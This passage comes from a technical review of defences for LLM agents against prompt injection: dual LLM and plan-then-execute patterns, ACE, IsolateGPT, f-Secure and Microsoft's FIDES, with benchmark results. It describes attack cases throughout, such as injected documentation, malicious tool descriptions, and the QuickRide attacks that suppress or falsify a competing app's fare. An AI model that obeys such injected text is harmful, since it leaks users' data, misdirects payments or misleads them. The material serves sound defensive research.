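| A separate model for each file | Tasks that cannot be divided up by file | Get itself moved or copied to the wrong place |

Plan-then-execute does poorly here. Even if the assistant commits to just two harmless-sounding commands, one that finds files and one that moves them, an injection could still make it find sensitive files and move them to a public network drive. Fixing the tools in advance gives little protection when the tools are this general and the plan leaves their arguments open.

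Beurer-Kellner and colleagues prefer the last design, in which a controlling model assigns each file to a separate model and receives only a yes or no, or one of a few set categories. This works well for the tax documents and the downloads folder. Renaming songs is harder, because a title is free text from an outside service. The controlling model would have to handle titles and existing file names as symbolic variables, since an attacker can choose both.

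### The software engineering agent

The software engineering agent reads online documentation, installs third-party packages, and writes and publishes code. The documentation or the packages may contain an injection. An attacker might want the agent to write insecure code, add a malicious package or send out secrets.

In the simplest design, the user approves sensitive actions such as downloading a package. This takes up the user's time, and it misses attacks in which the agent writes a harmful step into the code instead of performing it. For example, if the new code depends on a malicious package, the user may install the package later to make the program run.

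A second design restricts the agent to trusted documentation and code when it performs sensitive actions. This is safer if the developer chooses the sources well, but it greatly limits what the agent can do.

The safest design that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider is a strict version of the dual LLM pattern. A quarantined model reads a package's documentation and converts it into a formal list of the package's functions, with method names of at most 30 characters. The coding agent sees only this list, so it loses all the explanations and worked examples, which programmers often need to use an unfamiliar package correctly.

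Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think an injection is unlikely to survive this conversion. In a blog post with the same title as their paper, *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Willison (2025) is less sure, because a 30-character name can contain a short instruction. A length limit makes an attack harder but still lets the attacker choose the words.

Jacob and colleagues avoid the problem in an agent that fixes bugs. An ordinary dual LLM design doesn't suit this job because the privileged model can't read the bug report and would have to guess what to fix. Their quarantined model therefore reports the bug's location and type using only numbers and choices from fixed lists. It identifies each file by its position in a numbered list, so no name chosen by an attacker gets through. A planning model that has never seen the report proposes three ways to fix the bug,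 and a quarantined judge picks one by number.

They tested this agent along with the shopping agent and one that schedules meetings by email. All three handled untrusted content through this kind of restricted answer.

| Agent | Tasks completed, undefended | Tasks completed, defended | Attack success, undefended | Attack success, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 21.8% | 22.4% | 31.7% | 0% |
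| Meeting scheduling | 90.0% | 91.0% | 63.0% | 0% |
| Bug fixing | 68.3% | 45.0% | 98.9% | 0% |

The shopping and scheduling agents performed as well as before, since a few scores or time slots contain nearly everything they need. The bug-fixing agent lost about a third of its successful fixes, which Jacob and colleagues say is because ordinary language is important in real bug reports. The coding agent in the earlier case study would probably do worse without its documentation for a similar reason.

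Each agent faced only one prepared attack, but the zeros don't depend much on the choice of attack, because no free text can pass from the quarantined model to the privileged one. A hostile report can still point to the wrong lines of code and waste the agent's effort. Jacob and colleagues exclude such misinformation from their threat model.

The original dual LLM pattern has less evidence behind it. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, list it as "design only" in a comparison of defences, with no reported cost. They warn that researchers have mostly tested defences outside the model against fixed sets of attacks. In their small trial of Progent, a policy enforcer, attacks succeeded 4.2% of the time, and an attack adapted to the defence did no better, at 2.6%. They used a small model and one handwritten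 adaptive attack, so a more capable attacker might do better.

### Can a general-purpose agent be secure?

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend building agents for specific applications and combining several patterns in each. They think it "unlikely that general-purpose agents can provide meaningful and reliable safety guarantees" while agents and their defences rely on the current class of language models. They argue that better training and detection may help but will probably remain heuristic. They compare the problem to image recognition, where researchers have spent more than a decade trying to stop small, deliberate changes to a picture from fooling a model.

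Models have become much harder to deceive since the paper on these six patterns appeared. In June 2026, Willison discussed a challenge in which people emailed an agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 to try to extract a secret. About 6,000 attempts failed. He concluded that the labs' training seems to make attacks much harder, but he still advised against deploying a system in which an injection could do irreversible damage.

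The paper's view concerns guarantees rather than success rates, so results like this don't refute it. OpenAI has taken a similar position. In a December 2025 blog post quoted by Fortune (2025), the company wrote that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (Shadwell and Spânu, 2026) compares an agent to a customer service worker who can issue refunds. The employer expects some customers to deceive the worker, so it limits the refunds. ChatGPT has a comparable safeguard that checks whether information from a conversation is about to be sent to a third party, and if so, either asks the user to confirm the transfer or blocks it. This limits the damage a deceived model can do without restricting the agent to one application, but it covers only one kind of harm.

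Debenedetti and Tramèr, who co-wrote the paper, also helped develop a defence that challenges its view more directly. In *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees*, Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues (2026) built a web-browsing agent that can still choose each step as it goes. Before the agent sees a page, software replaces reviews, comments and other untrusted parts with labelled placeholders. The agent can ask a quarantined model any question about a hidden part, but the answer must be a number, a date, a yes or no, or a choice from a list.

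On ten test websites covering areas such as banking, email and shopping, agents completed about as many tasks with the defence as without it, at 1.05 to 1.84 times the cost. Half of the tasks required information from the hidden parts. In a separate test, no injected attacks succeeded.

This agent handles a much wider range of work than a résumé screener, and attackers can't inject instructions into it through the hidden text. The guarantee depends on an honest website owner and on correct labels for every part of the page, so it wouldn't hold on an arbitrary site. It also covers only the agent's choice of actions, so a dishonest review can still produce a misleading answer.

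Other researchers accept weaker guarantees in exchange for flexibility. In *Architecting Secure AI Agents*, Xiang, Zagieboylo and colleagues (2026) argue that general-purpose agents often have to change their plans midway, and that some security decisions depend too much on context for fixed rules. They would let a language model make those decisions, but show it only limited, structured information. This would give an attacker much less room to influence the model, though the agent's security would again depend partly on the model's judgement.

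The paper's pessimistic conclusion is therefore justified for an agent in which one model can read anything and use any tool. It is less convincing for agents that do many kinds of work but receive untrusted information only in restricted forms. Their design can guarantee limits on which actions an attacker can trigger, as long as someone has correctly identified the untrusted content.

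## Separating planning from tool selection: ACE

Several of the six patterns protect an agent's plan by having a model write it before reading any untrusted content. But the model plans from the user's request and a list of available tools, and it uses each tool's name and description to decide what to call. If a stranger wrote an entry in that list, untrusted text is in the prompt before planning starts.

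In *ACE* (short for Abstract-Concrete-Execute), Li, Mallick and colleagues (2025) propose an agent that plans without seeing the list of installed tools. A model writes a plan from the user's request alone, using tools it makes up, and a later stage looks for installed tools that can do the same jobs. In February 2026, Li and colleagues published a revised version with new tests.

### Tool descriptions as untrusted input

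A company that writes all of its agent's tools can trust their descriptions. But many agents also use tools from outside developers, and some public registries accept third-party submissions. *Spoofing the Toolbox* (2026) warns that a malicious tool in such a registry can have a description that is hard to tell from an honest one.

A tool description can harm the user by carrying a prompt injection. *A Survey of LLM-Driven AI Agent Communication* (2025) reports research showing that instructions hidden in a tool's documentation can influence an agent's planning and leak private data. A description can also mislead an agent without containing any instruction, so a filter that searches for suspicious commands would miss it. *ToolTweak* (2025) found that changing only a tool's name and description can greatly increase how often agents select it.

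A developer whose tool is selected receives the arguments of the call, which may be private, and controls the result. The developer of a payment tool, for example, could learn the user's bank details and falsely confirm that the money was sent.

Li and colleagues call third-party tools "apps". Each app has a description, a schema that defines its inputs and outputs, and the code that implements it. In both of their threat models, the attacker controls at least one app installed on the user's device, including its code and everything it returns. Descriptions and schemas are trustworthy in the weak threat model but can also be malicious in the strong one.

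The weak model may suit an app store whose staff check every listing but can't see the code running on a developer's server. It doesn't suit a registry that publishes whatever developers submit.

### Two earlier designs that trust descriptions

f-Secure, which Wu, Cecchetti and Xiao (2024), in *System-Level Defense against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, describe, keeps untrusted results away from the planner. A language model plans one step at a time, and ordinary software carries out each step, calling a separate model where the step needs one. A security monitor labels every result as trusted or untrusted and shows the planner only the trusted ones. Anything made from a mixture of the two counts as untrusted.

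In one test, a user asked the agent to read emails about budgets and notify a manager if any budget exceeded $1,000. The search returned two emails from coworkers, with budgets of $724 and $1,024, and one from an attacker. The planner received only the coworkers' emails, which were enough to show that the manager should be notified. f-Secure can therefore adjust its plan during a task, as long as the new information comes from a trusted source.

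Wu, Cecchetti and Xiao also prove a guarantee about the plan. Take a request *q* and two collections of information, Q₁ and Q₂, that contain the same trusted items but may differ in everything else. For every possible sequence of steps π, the guarantee is that

Pr[π | q, Q₁] = Pr[π | q, Q₂].

Changing an untrusted email therefore can't make any sequence of steps more or less likely. However, f-Secure labels tool descriptions as trusted, so the equation allows the plan to change when a description does. The proof holds only under the weak threat model.

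*IsolateGPT* (Wu, Roesner and colleagues, 2024) separates apps by running each in its own process, called a spoke, with its own language model and memory. A central hub receives the user's request, and its planning model reads the app descriptions and chooses which apps to use. Spokes can exchange messages only through the hub, in set formats and normally with the user's permission.

Suppose the user wants to email a file from a cloud drive. The email app's spoke sends the hub a request for the file, and the hub passes the request to the drive app if the user agrees. Wu, Roesner and colleagues don't try to prevent a hostile email from taking over the model in the email spoke, but that model would have to send another request through the hub to reach other documents on the drive.

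Researchers tried 1,598 attacks on IsolateGPT and on a version without isolation, where 20.2% succeeded. IsolateGPT showed a permission request with a warning in 7.6% of cases. The researchers didn't test how people would respond to the warnings, so the success rate against IsolateGPT could be from zero to 7.6%. Isolation added less than 30% to the running time for about three quarters of ordinary requests. In a sample of these requests, running with isolation cost 1.85 times as much as running without it.

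IsolateGPT treats apps as possibly malicious but assumes that someone reviews each app's functions and message formats before the store lists it. Its hub also relies on vetted descriptions to plan and to decide whether to warn the user.

### Three weaknesses in IsolateGPT

Li and colleagues attacked the public implementation of IsolateGPT, using an example from the IsolateGPT paper. A user wants to know the fare for a trip and has two ride apps, an honest one called MetroHail and a malicious one called QuickRide.

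| Attack | What IsolateGPT trusted | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Execution flow disruption | Raw app output in the coordinating model's prompt | The model stopped after QuickRide replied, never called MetroHail and reported a technical error |
| Execution manager hijack | Raw app output in the coordinating model's prompt | The user saw a MetroHail fare of $85, although MetroHail had returned $54 |
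| Planner manipulation | App descriptions in the planning model's prompt | The planner left out MetroHail, and the user saw only QuickRide's fare |

The disruption and hijack attacks work even if every description is honest. Isolation kept QuickRide out of MetroHail's process, but a model still had to read both replies to compare the fares, and QuickRide's reply could influence how the model handled MetroHail's. Wu, Roesner and colleagues had tested a similar attempt to inflate MetroHail's fare and found that isolation stopped it. In their test the malicious instructions stayed inside QuickRide's spoke, whereas Li and colleagues sent them out in its reply.

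These two results are more damaging to IsolateGPT than planner manipulation, because the system was designed to stop a compromised app from affecting the rest of it. Planner manipulation requires a dishonest description, which its designers assumed reviewers would catch. That attack shows how much the hub depends on the review.

Li and colleagues judge that f-Secure protects the plan and its execution under the weak threat model, but not private data. Under the strong threat model, they judge that it protects none of these. They demonstrated attacks only on IsolateGPT, so their assessment of f-Secure is based on its stated assumptions.

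### From a request to a running program

ACE's first stage, the abstract planner, receives only the user's request and, optionally, a trusted note about the agent's setting. The note can't include app descriptions or results. If the user asks the agent to load "file.txt" and summarise it, a model first invents two tools, DocumentLoader and TextSummarizer. Each has a name, a description and fixed input and output types, but no code.

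The model then writes a short program, the abstract plan, which works as follows.

1. Call DocumentLoader with the name of the file and store the text.
2. Call TextSummarizer on that text and store the summary.
3. Display the summary to the user and return it.

The program is written in a restricted form of Python. It can contain conditions and loops, but every variable has a fixed type, and it can't use most features that would make its behaviour hard to analyse. The plan doesn't refer to any installed app, so installing a malicious app can't change the plan.

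Next, the concrete planner looks for an installed app to match each invented tool. It discards apps whose descriptions have too low a similarity score with the tool's description. A model then checks each remaining app separately to see whether it can do the tool's job and, if so, writes code to convert the inputs and outputs.

ACE makes these decisions separately to counter planner manipulation. When the model considers MetroHail, QuickRide's description isn't in the prompt, so it can't cause the model to reject MetroHail. The model does see QuickRide's description when it considers QuickRide itself, so the description could still lead to an incorrect match. It might also affect the conversion code, which the same model writes.

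If several apps fit, the 2025 version of ACE chooses the combination that needs fewer privileges, such as access to files or the network. It pools the privileges of all the apps in each candidate plan, and chooses one plan over another if the first plan's privileges are a strict subset of the second's. For example, it chooses a plan that needs files and the network over one that also needs control of the system. If one plan needs only files and another only the network, neither set is a subset of the other, so ACE chooses at random.

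Before anything runs, ACE checks where information can go. The user labels the request and the data sources by sensitivity, and each app has a clearance for certain kinds of data. The labels form a lattice, an ordering that determines which kinds of data may flow where. In an example from the paper, a plan loads the user's bank details and passes them to an email app. The details are labeled "financial", but the email app is cleared only for "personal" data, so ACE rejects the plan. If no combination of apps passes the check, ACE stops with an error message.

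The check also catches less obvious leaks. For example, a loop might send the contents of a variable over the network and then load bank details into that variable. The first pass sends nothing private, but the second sends the bank details. ACE finds this leak by following the labels around the loop until they stop changing. It also detects a program that leaks information about a secret without copying it directly, by writing "0" or "1" depending on what the secret contains, because anything written under such a condition receives the secret's label.

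Finally, ACE runs the approved program. The program and each app run in separate containers, which are isolated environments with limited access to the computer. Ordinary software called the orchestrator passes all messages between them, so the apps can't communicate with each other directly. It also checks that each value has the right type and stops apps that use too much time or other resources.

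Li and colleagues ran their three attacks on ACE, and all failed. When QuickRide returned text instead of a number, ACE reported a type error for QuickRide and still displayed MetroHail's fare of $51.40. When QuickRide had the malicious description, ACE displayed both fares. But in the runs they show, the user's request named both apps, so the abstract plan already had a place for each. A request for "the fare" would leave more to the matching stage, which might choose only QuickRide.

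### Results on InjecAgent

*InjecAgent* (Zhan, Liang and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark of injections hidden in tool results. It pairs each of 17 user requests, such as asking for reviews of a dentist, with each of 62 attacker instructions, giving 1,054 cases. In 510 of them, the attacker wants to harm the user directly, for example by transferring money or unlocking a door. In the other 544, the attacker wants the agent to find private data and send it out.

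The original test starts after the agent has called the user's tool and received the hostile result, and measures what the agent does next. An agent based on GPT-4 followed the injected instruction in 24% of cases, and in 47% when Zhan and colleagues strengthened the wording. Li and colleagues started ACE earlier, so it had to write a plan and find the right app before it could receive a hostile result.

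ACE called none of the attackers' apps in any of the 1,054 cases, whichever models it used. The injections succeeded 7% of the time against Mistral-7B, a small model trained with StruQ, which teaches models to treat marked passages as data.

ACE's 0% attack success rate on InjecAgent follows from its design. The plan is complete before any app returns a hostile result, and no model reads the result to choose another app. The test therefore mainly confirms that the software follows the design. It doesn't test malicious descriptions, because InjecAgent puts its injections only in tool results. f-Secure also had a 0% attack success rate on InjecAgent with all four models tested, even though it trusts every description.

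The measure of security was also narrow, because a run counted as secure if ACE didn't call the attacker's app. Li and colleagues didn't count it as a failure if the user's own app returned false information, hostile text appeared in the final answer, or an app misused data it legitimately received. A run could also count as secure because ACE failed to find an app for the user's request and so never received the injection.

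Such failures were common in the 2025 version. With GPT-4o as the abstract planner and o3-mini as the concrete planner, ACE matched the right app in 82.1% of cases. When it found the right app, the program ran without error 91.7% of the time. A request succeeds only if both stages do, so the overall rate is the product of the two:

0.821 × 0.917 ≈ 0.753.

The paper reports 75.2%, and the small difference comes from rounding. Out of 1,054 requests, roughly 190 failed because ACE didn't match the right app, and about 70 more failed when the program ran.

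The revised version did better with the same pair of models, but results with other models moved in different directions.

| Models | Version | Right app matched | Ran without error after a match | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and o3-mini | 2025 | 82.1% | 91.7% | 75.2% |
| GPT-4o and o3-mini | 2026 | 86.1% | 99.2% | 85.3% |
| GPT-4o for both | 2025 | 55.3% | 85.4% | 47.2% |
| GPT-4o for both | 2026 | 84.3% | 99.1% | 83.6% |
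| Claude 3.7 Sonnet for both | 2025 | 81.3% | 82.1% | 66.7% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet for both | 2026 | 66.6% | 91.2% | 60.7% |

All of these models are old by late-2026 standards, and newer ones would probably write better plans and conversion code. GPT-4o's large improvement between versions suggests that the details of the system also matter a lot. Even the higher figures measure only whether ACE used the expected app without an error, and InjecAgent's simulated apps don't show whether the user got a correct answer.

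### The cost of planning without the tool list

One failure in the 2025 tests began with the request "Find my future flight". The abstract planner generated a tool for searching future flights by origin, destination and date. The installed app searched the user's existing reservations, which is probably what the user wanted. The matching model classified the two tools as having different purposes, so ACE couldn't continue. An ordinary agent would have had the reservation app in its list and might have interpreted the request correctly. Li and colleagues suggest that users could add more context to such requests, but this would make the agent less convenient.

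Errors can also arise after a correct match. In another case, the user asked for details about a file stored on Dropbox. ACE found the right app, but the conversion code looked for the file's size in the wrong part of the result, and the program crashed.

A more demanding test used three sets of about 20 requests each from LangChain, a company that makes software for building agents. The first set requires the agent to type words with a single tool, the second to type them with 26 separate tools, and the third to answer questions from a small database. ACE with GPT-4.1 completed 95%, 80% and 85.7% of the requests in these sets, compared with 100%, 100% and 95.2% for f-Secure with GPT-4 Turbo. IsolateGPT with GPT-4 had almost the same results as f-Secure.

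The gap is only a few tasks in each set, but ACE used a newer model, so some of the difference may come from planning without knowing which tools exist.

Matching also becomes slower and more expensive as the number of apps grows, because ACE may have to compare every invented tool with every installed app. With GPT-4.1, the average request cost 1 cent and took 11.7 seconds with the single typing tool, compared with 27 cents and 21.0 seconds with the 26 tools. The similarity filter would help a user with hundreds of apps if most of them were unrelated to the request.

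### What a malicious app can still do

The abstract plan limits a malicious app to the roles in the program, but ACE can still choose the app for one of those roles. Li and colleagues also tested ACE on Agent Security Bench, another collection of prompt injection attacks, and ACE called an attacker's app three times in 2,000 trials. In one case, the user asked about the risks and returns of investing in a new sector, and ACE selected the attacker's market analysis tool.

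They don't count these calls as security violations, because the apps suited the requests and the injections hadn't caused the calls. That is reasonable for a test of injections in tool results. Under the strong threat model, however, an attacker could give a malicious app a description that suits the request, and ACE would have no basis for rejecting the app.

Preferring apps with fewer privileges gives limited protection here. Developers declare which privileges their own apps need, so a dishonest developer can declare very few. The app's container should then restrict what it can reach, but an app can return a false fare without access to files. The rule might even favour this app over an honest competitor that needs more privileges.

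A false account number in a stranger's email would still reach the payment tool, as in the dual LLM pattern. The labels in the paper's examples mark data by how private it is, not by whether it is true, so the flow check wouldn't stop the payment.

ACE's protection against injected text depends on keeping app outputs out of its own models' prompts. The 2025 version of the paper states this as a general rule, while the 2026 version states only that no model uses outputs for control flow. An app may still run its own language model, for instance to find the account number in an email, and a hostile email could make that model return the wrong number. ACE would pass that number on as long as it had the right type.

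The flow check protects privacy only if the user labels every source of sensitive data, including the request itself. If someone forgets to mark a folder of medical records, ACE won't detect a plan that sends those records to the wrong app. Li and colleagues mention research on inferring labels automatically, but ACE doesn't include it. They give no formal guarantee that the check is sound, because Python's behaviour is too complex for them to prove it. Their threat model excludes attacks that break out of a container or infer secrets from signs such as timing.

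ACE also handles only single requests. After ACE summarises a document, the user might say "send that to whoever wrote it". The planner would need to know what "that" refers to, and the author's name might appear only in the document. Giving the planner the document would put untrusted text back in its prompt. The user could instead write a new request with the file name and the author's address, but would have to look up the address first.

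## Labels and fixed rules: Microsoft's FIDES

ACE writes its whole plan before any app runs, so it can respond to results only in ways the plan already allows for. Microsoft's FIDES keeps the ordinary agent loop, in which a model chooses one step at a time. Software around the model labels each piece of data with how far it is trusted and who may read it, and blocks any tool call that breaks fixed rules about those labels. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes the design and reports tests of it on AgentDojo.

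The technique, information-flow control, is much older than language models. Ordinary access control decides whether a program may have a piece of data, while information-flow control also governs where the data goes afterwards. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) gives the example of an agent that publishes software and may need a secret key to log in to a server. Access control would let the agent have the key, and information-flow control would let the agent send it only to that server.

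### Labels and how they combine

In FIDES, every piece of data has an integrity label and a confidentiality label. The integrity label is either trusted (T) or untrusted (U). In the simplest version, the confidentiality label is either public (L, for low) or secret (H, for high). Girrens and Wang trace the labels to two classic security models. Bell–LaPadula keeps sensitive data away from people who aren't authorised to see it, and Biba keeps unreliable data from influencing actions that need reliable inputs.

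When data comes from several sources, the result gets the strictest label of each kind. The symbol for combining labels is ⊔, called "join":

T ⊔ U = U and L ⊔ H = H.

A summary based on a public web page and a confidential company file is therefore both untrusted and secret. Labels that are ordered and can always be joined in this way form a lattice (strictly, a join semi-lattice). Two labels of each kind give four combinations. Trusted public data is at the bottom, with the fewest restrictions, and untrusted secret data is at the top.

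"Secret" is too crude for an office, where different people may read different files. The confidentiality label can instead be the set of people allowed to read the data. If A, B and C may read one document, and B, C and D may read another, then only people on both lists may read a text based on both:

{A, B, C} ⊔ {B, C, D} = {A, B, C} ∩ {B, C, D} = {B, C}.

An integrity label can also be the set of people who might have written the data. When data from two documents is combined, the result's label is the union of their sets, because anyone who could write to either document may have contributed to it.

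Reader sets can prevent leaks even when nobody is attacking. In an example from Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, Alex asks an agent to answer his unanswered email. Priya has sent him a preview of the quarterly sales, and Marco, who isn't allowed to see the figures yet, has written to ask about them. Once the agent has read both emails, anything it writes has the label {Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}, so it can't send Marco a reply without asking. If Priya had copied Marco on her email, the label would be {Alex, Marco} and the reply could go out.

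### Why one email taints the conversation

Software can track labels fairly precisely through an ordinary calculation because the inputs to each step are known. A language model reads its whole prompt at once, and nobody can reliably tell which passages influenced a given answer. *Systems Security Foundations* calls this an open problem and concludes that, for now, one has to assume that every input's labels apply to the output.

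FIDES makes the same assumption. It gives the conversation a context label, which is the join of the labels of everything the planning model has read. A single untrusted message makes the context untrusted, and later trusted messages cannot reverse this. Security researchers call this method taint tracking. In the bill-paying example, a basic agent with taint tracking would work as follows.

1. The user's request enters the conversation as trusted and public, the default for user messages.
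2. The model asks to read the email. Its request gets the context label, which is still trusted.
3. The software checks the call against the rules. Reading an email is harmless, so the call goes ahead.
4. The result gets the join of the labels of the call, its arguments and any data the tool read. A stranger wrote the email, so the result is untrusted. If a tool also changes stored data, that data gets the same label, so a note based on the email will still be untrusted next week.
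5. The email joins the conversation and the context becomes untrusted. The model asks to make the payment, and the software refuses.

The software blocks the action whether the email contains an attack or a legitimate bill, and whether or not the email influenced the model. This makes the check hard to bypass, but the agent is nearly useless once it has opened the inbox.

Two proposed methods could make the labels less strict, though FIDES uses neither. Costa and colleagues mention one that finds which messages influenced an answer and generates the answer again from those alone. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) suggests labels that measure how much information an output carries from each input. More tasks could then go ahead, but a wrong estimate could let an attacker's influence go unnoticed.

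### The two rules

The first rule covers consequential calls, such as paying a bill or deleting a file. The software allows one only if the model decided on it in a trusted context and every argument is trusted as well. If the call has the label ℓ and its arguments have the labels ℓ₁ to ℓₙ, the integrity part of

ℓ ⊔ ℓ₁ ⊔ … ⊔ ℓₙ

must be T.

The second rule covers calls that send data to someone, and requires every recipient to be allowed to read that data. This rule alone doesn't stop an injection from making the agent send a message, but it does prevent the message from revealing data to anyone who isn't allowed to read it.

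A developer can require both rules for a tool, or accept a call that passes either one. Suppose a user asks an agent to send a draft budget to a new auditor who isn't yet permitted to read it. The call breaks the second rule, but if the agent has read only trusted material, it passes the first and can be allowed on the assumption that the user meant to share the budget. This exception is called robust declassification. An injection can't use this exception, because reading the injection makes the context untrusted.

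### Hiding text from the planning model

FIDES keeps the context trusted for longer by storing untrusted text in variables, as in the dual LLM pattern. It checks each field of a tool's result and hides the field only if showing it would make the context label stricter. An agent that searches an inbox might see the date of each email but only variable names in place of the subject and body.

When the model passes a variable to a tool, the text hidden in the variable keeps its own label. A trusted call can therefore have an untrusted argument, and a rule can treat each argument differently. For a tool that sends messages, the developer might require a trusted recipient but allow untrusted text in the message.

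The planning model can also read a variable's contents, but this taints the context, whereas f-Secure never shows its planner untrusted results. The planning model can instead send a question about the variable to a quarantined model, which has no tools. The answer goes into a new variable and is as untrusted as the text it came from.

The planning model can specify the form of the answer, such as a yes or no, a choice from a list, or free text. The software enforces this with constrained decoding, which prevents the quarantined model from generating anything in another form. FIDES orders the types by how much information they can carry:

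yes/no ⊑ choice from a list ⊑ free text.

A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit. A choice among three options carries at most log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits, and free text has no fixed limit. The answer's type becomes part of the label, so a rule can let the agent act on an untrusted yes or no but not on untrusted text. Jacob and colleagues' agents also rely on restricted answers, but FIDES lets the developer decide for each tool which types are safe enough.

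The label stays the same however many yes-or-no questions the agent asks, because joining two yes-or-no labels gives another yes-or-no label. Twenty yes-or-no answers have more than a million possible combinations, and an attacker who wrote the untrusted text may be able to choose among them. The attacker still can't put a sentence into the planning model's prompt, but can steer the model toward one of the actions it was already considering.

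### The meeting request

Whether an agent has to look at hidden data at all depends on the task. Costa and colleagues call a task data-independent if one sequence of actions completes it whatever the data contains. If D is the set of possible data and S(d) is the set of action sequences that complete the task for data d, the task is data-independent when

⋂ S(d) ≠ ∅, taken over every d in D.

Forwarding the three latest emails to a colleague is data-independent because the agent can pass them on as variables. Summarising them first is also data-independent, although it requires the quarantined model. A hostile email could still make that model return an empty summary.

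In a data-dependent task, the right actions depend on the content of the data. For example, a user might ask the agent to read the three latest emails and create a calendar event if one of them contains a meeting request. FIDES can do this as follows.

1. The planning model fetches the emails, and the software hides their contents in a variable.
2. The planning model asks the quarantined model whether there is a meeting request. The answer can only be yes or no.
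3. The planning model looks at the answer.
4. If it is yes, the planning model asks the quarantined model to extract the details of the event, which go into a second variable.
5. The planning model passes that variable to the calendar tool.

One of the emails might propose a meeting on Friday at 3pm with Alice and Charlie. The planning model's input shows that someone wants a meeting, but not when or with whom. An attacker could get a false meeting added to the calendar and choose its time and participants, but couldn't make the agent forward the inbox.

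The strict form of the first rule would block this plan, because both the yes-or-no answer and the event details came from untrusted emails. To allow the plan, the developer has to make an exception for the answer, on the grounds that a single bit is unlikely to carry an injection, and also accept untrusted event details as arguments.

A list of options works the same way. Costa and colleagues suggest a list with actions such as scheduling a meeting, sending an out-of-office reply and forwarding an email. A hostile email might get the quarantined model to pick any of these, so a developer should list only actions that would be acceptable if an attacker chose them.

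### Results on AgentDojo

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, against the AgentDojo attack that had worked best on it. The benchmark has no labels, so they added them, marking a field as untrusted if any of the benchmark's attackers used it. If an attacker used the body of one email, for instance, all email bodies were marked untrusted.

The basic agent had 152 confirmed successful injections, FIDES without its rules had 21, and FIDES with them had none. The 21 succeeded because nothing stopped the model from opening a variable and following instructions it found there. The basic agent also had no confirmed injections with the rules, so hiding text in variables wasn't necessary for security in this test. Hiding text helped by letting the agent do more work under the rules.

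"Confirmed" leaves out some cases that AgentDojo counted as successes. In some, the rules had blocked the call. In others, they permitted what the attacker wanted, such as a calendar event with no participants. Another attack made the agent recommend a particular place in its answer to the user, which FIDES doesn't try to prevent. The zero therefore means that no attack broke the rules, although some still influenced the agent. And since the labels came from the benchmark's own attacks, the test couldn't reveal an attack through a field that someone had wrongly labelled as trusted.

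The next table gives the percentage of tasks each agent completed when nobody was attacking. The last row is the plain average of the four settings.

| Setting | Basic, no rules | Basic, with rules | FIDES, no rules | FIDES, with rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 75.0 | 37.0 | 63.5 | 59.0 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 50.0 | 41.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 65.0 | 52.5 |
| Slack | 93.3 | 20.0 | 63.8 | 47.6 |
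| Average | 84.3 | 41.9 | 60.6 | 50.0 |

Costa and colleagues emphasise that, with the rules on, FIDES completed about 8 percentage points more tasks than the basic agent. But if a company switched from an unprotected agent to FIDES with the rules on, its completion rate would fall by 34 points.

FIDES did much worse than the basic agent in the travel setting. Many travel tasks use tools that may run in an untrusted context as long as no private data leaks, so the basic agent could read hotel reviews and continue the task. FIDES hid the reviews in variables, which GPT-4o often handled badly.

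A stronger model reduced this problem. With o1, a reasoning model that OpenAI also released in 2024, FIDES with rules completed 64.5% of tasks in workspace, 68.0% in travel, 56.2% in banking and 54.3% in Slack. Its average was 16 points above that of the basic agent with rules, but 23 points below that of the basic agent without them. In travel, the basic agent with rules remained ahead, at 75.0%.

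Under the rules in this test, even a perfect model should complete only the data-independent tasks, which make up 95% of the tasks in workspace and 90% in travel, but only about 56% in banking and 57% in Slack. FIDES with o1 was already close to this limit in banking and Slack. Many of the banking tasks that aren't data-independent require the agent to follow instructions in a file, which the rules are meant to prevent.

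GPT-4o sometimes completed a task that the rules should have blocked. In one banking task, the agent has to change the user's password if it finds a suspicious transaction. GPT-4o could see the amounts and dates, which were labeled trusted, but not the descriptions, which were hidden. It judged a large transaction suspicious and changed the password. This broke no rule, because the decision used only trusted data. At a real bank, whoever sends a payment chooses the amount, so a careful developer might not label amounts as trusted.

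The tested version also differed from the full design, which limits what the results show. It left out constrained decoding, which Costa and colleagues considered unnecessary for most AgentDojo tasks, so the results provide little evidence about whether typed answers are safe in practice. For consequential calls, it checked only whether the model had made the decision in a trusted context, not whether the arguments were trusted.

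### Fewer requests for approval

*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, February 2026) argues that such comparisons are unfair to FIDES. Most of the developers of FIDES worked on the paper. Unprotected agents often ask a person to approve each consequential action, but benchmarks count a task as complete no matter how many approvals it needed. The team therefore measured how many AgentDojo tasks an agent could finish without human help. The basic agent had to ask for approval before every consequential call, and the other agents asked only when a call broke the rules.

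The FIDES team also built a successor, PRUDENTIA, which gives the planning model information about the labels and rules so that it can take them into account when planning. The results below are from 2025 and are for GPT-5.

| Agent | Tasks completed with no approvals | Tasks completed with unlimited approvals | Approvals needed in completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 35.1% | 72.3% | 52.0 |
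| Basic with rules | 43.4% | 72.3% | 40.4 |
| FIDES | 57.1% | 78.9% | 41.3 |
| PRUDENTIA | 72.7% | 80.0% | 7.3 |

Measured this way, FIDES completed more tasks than the basic agent, with or without approvals. But with GPT-5, FIDES needed at least as many approvals in total as the basic agent with rules, and the large reduction in approvals came with PRUDENTIA.

PRUDENTIA's advantage comes partly from being able to ask the user to vouch for a piece of data instead of approving each action. If an email lists ten jobs, the user can endorse the email once, and the software relabels it as trusted. Otherwise the user might have to approve ten separate calls. But after the endorsement, the rules no longer stop the agent from acting on anything the user overlooked in the email. Kolluri and colleagues assume that people would reject calls caused by an injection, and leave the design of the approval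 screens to future work.

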